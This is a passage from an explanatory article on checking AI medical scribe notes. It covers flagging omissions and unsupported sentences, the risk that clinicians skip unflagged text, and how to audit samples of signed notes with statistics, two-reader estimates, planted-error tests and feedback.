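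Both methods still missed most notes with omissions. When a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, the series of steps caught none of the 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. These omissions still matter to a doctor who reads only one section.

Neither method's original settings worked well on real scribe notes. Fox and colleagues ran both on 87 notes from the census with a verified omission and 174 with no verified error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. After the researchers adjusted its threshold on these notes, the rates were 32.2% and 5.2%. If 15 of a doctor's 100 notes had such an omission, it would flag about five of them and about four of the other 85, and ten notes with omissions would get no warning. (Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed.)

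A ranked list also depends on judgements of importance, which are unstable. Without written criteria, two language models agreed on the importance of facts little more than chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better, at 0.66, in a comparison that used a written rubric, although the models and facts were different. A physician on the team then regraded ten facts that the software had marked critical. The physician agreed with only one of those ratings at first and with six after reviewing the context, but considered all ten facts clinically material. Even so, doctors may stop responding to warnings if too many are marked critical.

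Even a perfect fact list would lack anything nobody said aloud, though recall comparison might catch some of that. The list also doesn't reveal invented statements, because a note can include every fact on the list and still contain false statements. A clinic would need a second check for those.

### Marking the transcript as well as the draft

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine the two checks. Their software puts red flags on unsupported sentences in the draft and blue flags on important source sentences that the draft seems to omit. The blue flags are on the source because an omission leaves no text in the note to flag.

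A language model scores each draft sentence five times for how well it is supported, and the software flags sentences whose average score is at or below a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off using documents in which GPT-5 had already labelled the errors. They chose the lowest value that left an unsupported sentence unflagged in no more than 15% of the documents, after a small correction for sample size. For omissions, they set cut-offs for importance and coverage together, and limited the average share of omissions left unflagged to 15%.

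On doctor-patient conversations, the software flagged 13.7% of the draft's sentences, including 87.5% of the unsupported ones. It also flagged 29.3% of the transcript's sentences, covering 88.7% of the omissions. For long discharge summaries, the doctor would have to read about 236 flagged source sentences per document, nearly two-thirds of the source.

The 15% limits hold on average, for documents like those used to set the cut-offs, and only if GPT-5's labels are right. When two clinicians labelled a small sample of the conversations, the average share of omissions left unflagged was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. GPT-5 also used clinician-written notes as a guide to what was important. Fox and colleagues found an average of 7.1 material discrepancies in notes from the same collection of conversations, so CARE may treat some important facts as unimportant because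 the original clinician left them out.

### Whether readers skip what has no flag

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that doctors may assume the software has checked the sentences it didn't highlight. The risk is greatest with methods that look for inconsistency across repeated answers, because they miss false claims that the model repeats every time.

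In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008), Vertanen and Kristensson tested whether underlining low-confidence words in red helps people correct speech recognition errors. Sixteen volunteers from a university dictated short paragraphs and clicked on the recogniser's mistakes, with and without the underlining. With it, they corrected more of the errors that the software underlined and fewer of the errors it didn't, although the second difference could be due to chance. Overall, they corrected 84% of errors with underlining and 81% without, which was not a significant improvement.

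The closest test with clinicians is a small experiment by Bedi and colleagues. Three clinicians, all co-authors, completed 75 reviews, 37 with flags and 38 without. In each review, they highlighted important source sentences missing from a summary, then edited the summary. The paper's averages imply that they highlighted about 67% of flagged omissions and 51% of unflagged ones, though it doesn't report these rates separately.

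| Task | Errors with a flag | Errors without a flag | Comparison without the tool | Average time with and without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers correcting dictation errors | 92% | 71% | 81% and 82% for the same two kinds of error | 9.7 and 9.0 seconds per paragraph |
| Clinicians highlighting omissions | About 67% | About 51% | 50% of all omissions | 11.3 and 11.4 minutes per review |
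| Clinicians editing unsupported sentences | 51% | 58% | 47% of all unsupported sentences | Same reviews |

The clinicians don't seem to have skipped unflagged material. They found about half of the unflagged omissions, roughly the same as the rate for all omissions without the tool. But they had about 11 minutes per document and were told to look for missing content, so they may have searched more thoroughly than a doctor would between patients.

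The paper's main result, a rise in "assisted coverage" of omissions from 50.4% to 79.0%, is also less impressive than it looks because it counts an omission as covered if the software displayed it, even if the clinician ignored it. Coverage by the clinicians' own highlighting rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. By GPT-5's count, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags, so there is no evidence yet that the flags made the finished summaries more complete.

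More accurate flags may not be enough to change this. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave 42 professional editors machine translations with possible errors highlighted. The effects of highlights made by people and by software differed only modestly, and the highlights' usefulness depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed.

### When flags help and when they hurt

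Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors and a checker flags 80 of them. Without flags, the doctor corrects 42%, the detection rate from the earlier worked example. With flags, the total depends on how she treats each group:

errors corrected = (80 × chance of correcting a flagged error) + (20 × chance of correcting an unflagged error)

| How the doctor reviews | Flagged errors corrected (of 80) | Unflagged errors corrected (of 20) | Total |
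|---|---|---|---|
| Reads without any flags | 34 | 8 | 42 |
| Corrects 90% of flagged errors and skips the rest | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Corrects half of flagged errors and skips the rest | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Corrects 90% of flagged errors and reads the rest as before | 72 | 8 | 80 |

(The first row counts the same 80 and 20 errors, although the doctor sees no flags.)

If she stops checking everything else, she has to correct more than 52.5% of the flagged errors to do better than before. She may not manage that, since the clinicians who tested CARE edited only 51% of the flagged unsupported sentences, and many false alarms could lower the rate further. A doctor who already catches 85% of errors would do worse relying only on the flags, even if she corrected every flagged error, because she would then catch only 80%.

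A hospital that counts only the total may also miss which errors remain. If the 20 unflagged errors are all omissions, the doctor in the second row corrects 30 more errors overall but goes from catching eight omissions to none.

*SpanUQ* recommends telling readers that unflagged text may still contain errors, and avoiding designs that suggest someone has verified it. A green tick beside each unflagged sentence would give that false impression. Another option is to hide the flags until the doctor has read the draft once. She would then have checked the unflagged text herself, but she would lose much of the time the flags might save. And if she knew the flags were coming, she might not read very carefully the first time.

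## Auditing a sample of notes

A hospital that gives its clinicians flags, source links or a recall box can't tell from the signed notes alone whether the clinicians now catch more errors. Someone has to take a selection of notes, called an audit sample, and check them a second time against what was said in the visit.

To measure how well clinicians review AI-drafted notes, an auditor needs the draft, the signed note and the recording or transcript. Auditing only the drafts measures only the scribe's performance. If the auditor has only the signed notes, a clean note may have started as a clean draft or as a bad one that the clinician corrected, and the auditor can't tell which.

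### Comparing the draft, the signed note and the source

Before seeing the signed note, the auditor checks the draft against the recording and lists the draft's errors, including omissions. The auditor then opens the signed note and marks which of those errors the clinician corrected. Finally, the auditor checks the clinician's other changes, since some will have corrected errors the auditor missed and others may have introduced new ones.

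The order matters because an auditor who reads the signed note first will easily spot the errors the clinician corrected but may miss the ones the clinician left in, making the clinician's review look better than it was.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) is a good model for such an audit. It covered 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated at two American health organisations. Speech recognition software produced the first version of each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own transcript from the audio, replaying it at different speeds, and compared each version with that transcript. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

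| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists accounted for most of this fall in errors, which *For the record* cites as the effect of human review. They removed about 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the physicians then removed about half of the remaining 41. Anyone who had compared only the first and last versions would have credited the physicians with the whole fall. A doctor who uses an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so the physicians' correction rate is the more relevant figure. It may still be a poor guide, because the transcriptionists had presumably left the errors that were hardest to notice, and the physicians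 may have read less carefully knowing that a professional had already checked the text.

A dictated note should match the recording almost word for word, but a scribe's note leaves remarks out, and the auditor has to judge whether they mattered. The hospital therefore needs to define an error in writing and use the same definition in every audit. Fox and colleagues showed that the reviewer's instructions alone can greatly change the error count, so a change of definition could easily look like a change in the scribe's performance.

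The auditor also has to get the recording before the hospital deletes it. Some organisations may delete it as soon as the clinician signs, which can take a long time. In the dictation study, half the physicians' reviews took more than 23 hours and one took 146 days. The safest approach is to select visits on the day they happen and keep those recordings until the audit is finished. Patients should be told that the hospital may keep recordings for this purpose. The hospital should not tell clinicians which visits it has selected, because they may review those notes more carefully.

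### How many notes to check

Suppose a share *p* of signed notes contains a serious error, and an auditor checks *n* notes chosen at random. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty note, the auditor needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty note, a reviewer needs to sample 59 notes if 5% are faulty and 299 if 1% are. Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives about the same numbers. A short run of clean notes is therefore weak evidence that faults are rare.

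| Notes checked, all clean | Highest fault rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the outpatient trial described earlier, compared only 18 pairs of notes because practical constraints before its launch limited data collection. That was enough for a rough comparison of quality scores. But if 5% of the scribe's notes contained a serious error, there would be a 40% chance that none of the 18 sampled had one.

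Once an auditor finds some faults, the hospital can calculate an interval for the fault rate. Physicians at UC Davis rated 356 drafts and found 19 seriously faulty, a rate of 5.3% with a 95% interval of about 3.4% to 8.2%. For a hospital that produces 10,000 drafts a month, that interval corresponds to about 340 to 820 seriously faulty drafts. The interval accounts only for chance and is calculated as if each draft were independent. The typical physician rated 11 drafts, and drafts from the same physician probably resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Taylor and colleagues report that most physicians rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, despite repeated reminders, which could have biased the results.

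Audits usually check too few notes from each clinician to compare one clinician with another. Suppose 100 doctors are equally careful, and 5% of the notes each doctor signs are faulty. If an auditor checks ten notes from each, about 60 doctors will have no faulty notes in their sample and about nine will have two or more. These differences are due to chance, so they don't justify praising the first group or retraining the second.

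The detection rate takes even more work to measure, because its precision depends on the number of errors in the sample rather than the number of notes. At the UC Davis rate, 300 drafts would include about 16 with a serious error. If clinicians corrected half of them, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from 28% to 72%, too wide to be of much use. Narrowing it to ten percentage points either way would take about 96 errors, which means checking about 1,800 drafts. At ten minutes each, that is 300 hours. A hospital could also count less serious errors, which are more common, but clinicians may not catch those at the same rate.

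### Random samples and samples weighted to risk

An auditor can find more errors per hour by concentrating on notes more likely to contain them. Obvious candidates are notes that record a medication change or an allergy, notes of visits with an interpreter, and notes signed without edits. The hospital could also select visits for which several speech recognisers produced conflicting transcripts, the signal that Karbalaie and colleagues tested.

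Suppose a clinic signs 2,000 notes a month, 400 of them in these higher-risk groups, and the auditor has time to review 200. The error rates in this example are invented.

| | Notes per month | Share with a serious error | Random sample | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk notes | 400 | 12% | 40 | 150 |
| Other notes | 1,600 | 3% | 160 | 50 |
| Faulty notes the auditor can expect | | | 9.6 | 19.5 |

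The weighted sample contains about twice as many faulty notes, so its fault rate of 9.75% overstates the clinic's true rate, which is 4.8% in this example. To estimate the true rate, the auditor multiplies the rate in each group by that group's share of all notes and adds the results: 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 3% = 4.8%. The corrected rate is still less precise than an unweighted sample's, with a margin of about four percentage points either way instead of three, because only 50 notes represent four-fifths of the clinic's notes.

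So a weighted sample is better for finding errors that clinicians can learn from, and a random one for tracking the overall error rate. A clinic can split its 200 notes between the two. It should always include some random notes, because people pick risky notes based on the errors they already know about, and an update to the scribe may introduce new ones.

Nobody knows whether a clinician will edit a note until the clinician signs it, and by then the recording may be gone. The hospital can solve this by keeping the recordings from a random tenth of visits, for example, and choosing the weighted sample from those after the clinicians have signed.

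### The treating clinician or an independent auditor

At UC Davis, the treating physicians checked the AI drafts of their own notes. This is inexpensive, and filling in the review form took a median of 38 seconds, not counting the time spent reading the draft. The treating physician also knows what the patient looked like and what happened after the recording stopped.

But a doctor who forgot a remark when signing the note will probably not remember it during the audit. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians' perspective and the time since the visit could have biased their ratings, and suggest that several reviewers compare drafts with transcripts in future. Self-audit would measure review even less reliably, because doctors would have to report errors in notes they had signed.

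An independent auditor can hear the forgotten remark on the recording, but can't know about a swelling that the doctor felt and never mentioned, and may mark the doctor's correct addition as a fabrication. This would happen frequently, because clinicians often add information from outside the recording. The auditor should therefore send doubtful items to the treating clinician within a day or two, while the clinician still remembers some of the visit.

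Careful auditors miss errors too. In the dictation study, two annotators independently marked the same 33 notes. Between them they found 329 errors, but they both found only 171 of these. Most of the other 158 were minor changes to ordinary English words, but 32 involved clinical information. The annotators had a reference transcript and no patients waiting, so an auditor working alone in a busy hospital should expect to miss some errors.

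### Estimating the errors both readers missed

If two people check the same notes independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both of them missed. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived it for two people looking for misprints. Suppose the notes contain *M* errors. The clinician notices each with probability *p* and the auditor with probability *q*, so on average the clinician finds *Mp* errors, the auditor finds *Mq* and both find *Mpq*. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves *M*:

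total errors ≈ (errors the clinician found × errors the auditor found) ÷ errors both found

If the clinician corrects 12 errors, the auditor finds 15, and nine errors are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20. Together they found 18 different errors, so about two remain that neither noticed. The clinician's estimated detection rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. An auditor can get the same figure more directly by dividing the nine shared errors by the 15 the auditor found.

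Klazar (2025) likens the method to a conjuring trick in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. The estimate is not very stable with numbers this small. If the two readers had both found seven of the same errors instead of nine, it would be about 26, and if they had both found 11, it would be about 16. Someone also has to confirm that each of the clinician's 12 corrections fixed a real error, since a change of style would otherwise be counted as one.

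Polya called the independence of the two readers "an essential assumption", and it often fails because some errors are hard for everybody to spot. Suppose a set of drafts contains 20 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and the clinician and the auditor each catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Each then finds 18 errors, and they share about 13, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of 25 errors instead of 40, and a detection rate for the clinician of 72% instead of 45%. The estimated total is too low because the readers miss mostly the same subtle errors, so their findings overlap more than they would if the readers were independent, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

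Software engineers have tested such estimates on documents whose defects they already knew. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared several versions of the method, including some that allow for differences in how hard defects are to find. It used inspections of requirements documents by professionals at NASA. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low. A hospital is unlikely to pay four people to check each note, so it should treat the two-reader estimate as a minimum.

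A clinician and an auditor might share fewer blind spots than two inspectors of the same document, because the clinician works partly from memory and the auditor from a recording. The estimate could even be too high if the clinician mostly caught things nobody had said aloud and the auditor mostly caught remarks the clinician had forgotten. But shared blind spots seem more likely, as they do when a doctor compares a draft with her own recall.

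### Planted errors as a test of vigilance

Audits of ordinary notes are slow mainly because serious errors are rare. A hospital could instead plant known errors in drafts and count how many its clinicians correct. It would need only 96 drafts to test 96 planted errors, compared with about 1,800 to find that many naturally occurring ones.

Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately whether the threat was a test, and the software records the share of inserted threats that each screener detects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass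 a test before they return to work.

At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of the planted images. That may overstate how well they would detect real weapons. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. Some objects seemed to pass through other things in the bag, and some guns lay where no attacker would hide them. The researchers point out that screeners could start looking for the flaws instead of the weapons.

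Clinicians could likewise learn to recognise typical planted errors, such as doses that are always wrong by a factor of ten. Briand and colleagues cite an argument that defects planted in software are much easier to find than natural ones. A hospital should therefore plant errors that auditors have found in the same scribe's drafts. It also needs to plant enough of them to estimate detection rates precisely. If one clinician corrects 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for that clinician's detection rate is 39% to 78%. With 600 planted errors spread over 30 clinicians, the hospital could estimate the group's average rate to within about four percentage points.

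Planting errors may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary screens contained one. When the researchers added extra screens that always had a T and showed students where it was after each answer, students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens without more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

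But when the students had to look for both T and O and the extra screens contained only one of these letters, they got no better at finding the other. A hospital that planted only wrong doses might therefore train its clinicians to spot wrong doses without helping them notice a missing allergy. Reading a clinical note is very different from searching for letters, so it is uncertain whether either result would carry over.

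An airport can remove a fake gun from the screen as soon as the screener responds, but a wrong dose planted in a draft note could end up in the patient's record if the clinician overlooks it. No published scribe programme appears to plant errors in live drafts, so there are no tested safeguards to copy.

The safest design keeps planted errors out of the live system. The clinician reviews a practice copy of a draft in separate software that can't write to the chart, order a drug or release anything to the patient. The disadvantage is that clinicians who know it is a practice copy may read it more carefully than usual.

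Planting errors in live drafts would give a better picture of ordinary review, but it would require much stronger safeguards. The software would have to keep the untouched draft, reveal the planted error when the clinician clicks to sign, and restore the original text before anything reached the record. Until then, it would have to block anyone from copying, coding or ordering from the draft. A clinician might still read a false dose and repeat it to the patient, which the software could not undo. The risk is hard to justify when testing with a practice copy answers much the same question. A hospital that goes ahead should at least exclude urgent cases and have a second person confirm every day that no planted error remains.

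### Whether audits change how clinicians review

Measuring how clinicians review notes may not improve their reviewing. The best evidence on whether it does comes from Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026), a systematic review of 292 randomised trials in which researchers measured health professionals' work and showed them the results. The trials go up to June 2020, and most were about prescribing or ordering tests.

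Among the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback and measured yes-or-no outcomes, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and a quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline. In a meta-analysis that gave more weight to larger trials, the average gain was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). More than half of the groups in the trials also received some education, so feedback alone may have a smaller effect.

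The doctor in the earlier worked example catches 42% of serious errors and signs about 3.1 faulty notes a week. Raising the catch rate by 6.2 percentage points would reduce this to about 2.8, or about one fewer faulty note every three weeks. The gain could be larger, since Cochrane found bigger effects where performance was already poor. It could also be smaller, because doctors can't simply decide to notice more errors the way they can decide to prescribe fewer antibiotics.

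Feedback has an advantage over a general warning because it shows doctors which errors they missed. Cochrane found larger effects when the data described the individual's own practice, when the feedback involved a respected colleague who knew the recipient, and when it came with an action plan. Comparison with top performers helped, but comparison with the average of all peers had no significant effect. Contrary to the reviewers' expectations, trials that repeated the feedback reported smaller effects. These findings mostly come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials may explain them, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a monthly report works better than an occasional conversation.

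Reviewers can follow the advice to give individual feedback even with only ten notes per doctor, which are too few to give a useful estimate of one doctor's fault rate. For example, if a patient mentioned a penicillin rash and the signed note omits it, a colleague can play the doctor that part of the recording, point out the omission and discuss how to catch the next one. Comparisons with top performers would require larger samples or planted errors.

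Neither the UC Davis pilot nor Guo and colleagues' comparison of drafts with signed notes measured how many errors clinicians corrected. UC Davis now plans long-term monitoring. Because human checks may take too much work to continue indefinitely, it is also studying how well the vendor's editing figures match physicians' ratings. Using those figures in place of most human checks is a sensible way to save effort, as long as someone regularly repeats the human check to confirm that the two still agree.

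Clinicians might also respond to an audit by trying to look diligent. If they learn that auditors are more likely to pick unedited notes, they can change one word in each note to avoid being selected. Briand and colleagues describe a similar risk in software inspection, where inspectors may be tempted to find only a passing number of defects if managers set a threshold.

*Reconsidering performance management to support innovative changes in health care services* is more reassuring because it finds almost no reports of such side effects from audit and feedback, in sharp contrast to financial incentives. The finding rests on an older Cochrane review of 140 trials, and researchers who didn't look for token edits or similar behaviour would not have reported it. Still, the contrast is a good reason to keep audit results separate from pay.

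Edits made only for show don't improve a clinician's detection rate, because the auditor counts corrected errors rather than changed words. Deletions are harder to audit. A doctor who isn't sure whether the patient mentioned chest tightness can delete the sentence reporting it so that no auditor will call it a fabrication. If the patient did mention it, the doctor has created an omission, which the auditor will catch only by also counting errors that clinicians introduce.

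### Errors after signing

An audit that stops at the signed note misses the harm an error does afterwards. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should follow errors into later notes, referrals, orders, billing codes, registries and summaries written by other AI tools. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, for example, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. If a scribe records the wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat the error. Copying and pasting already spreads errors through health records, and Sorin and Klang see scribes as another way for errors to get in.

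Their article is a short commentary without peer review or new data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They propose that studies check whether the information was complete and correct when someone reused it, whether anyone corrected it and whether it affected care.

An audit is a natural starting point for studying how errors spread, because it produces a list of known errors in signed notes. Auditors can't ethically leave an error in place to see how far it spreads, so they would have to correct the note and then look back at what happened between signing and correction. A fast audit gives errors less time to spread, which protects patients better but leaves less to study. Correcting the note also doesn't correct the copies, so if a referral letter with the wrong dose has already gone out, someone has to contact the specialist who received it.

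Wrong statements are much easier to trace than omissions. An auditor can search later notes for a wrong dose. But if a note omits a patient's rash from penicillin, the auditor would have to look for later decisions that the rash should have changed, such as a prescription for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

An error can also become harder to detect as it spreads. If the scribe draws on the existing chart, a wrong dose in a March note may reappear in the draft note for a June visit. A clinician who checks that draft against the chart will find the same dose in both, and so will an auditor who relies on the chart. Unless the patient mentions the right dose in June, the best evidence of the mistake is the March recording, which the hospital has probably deleted.
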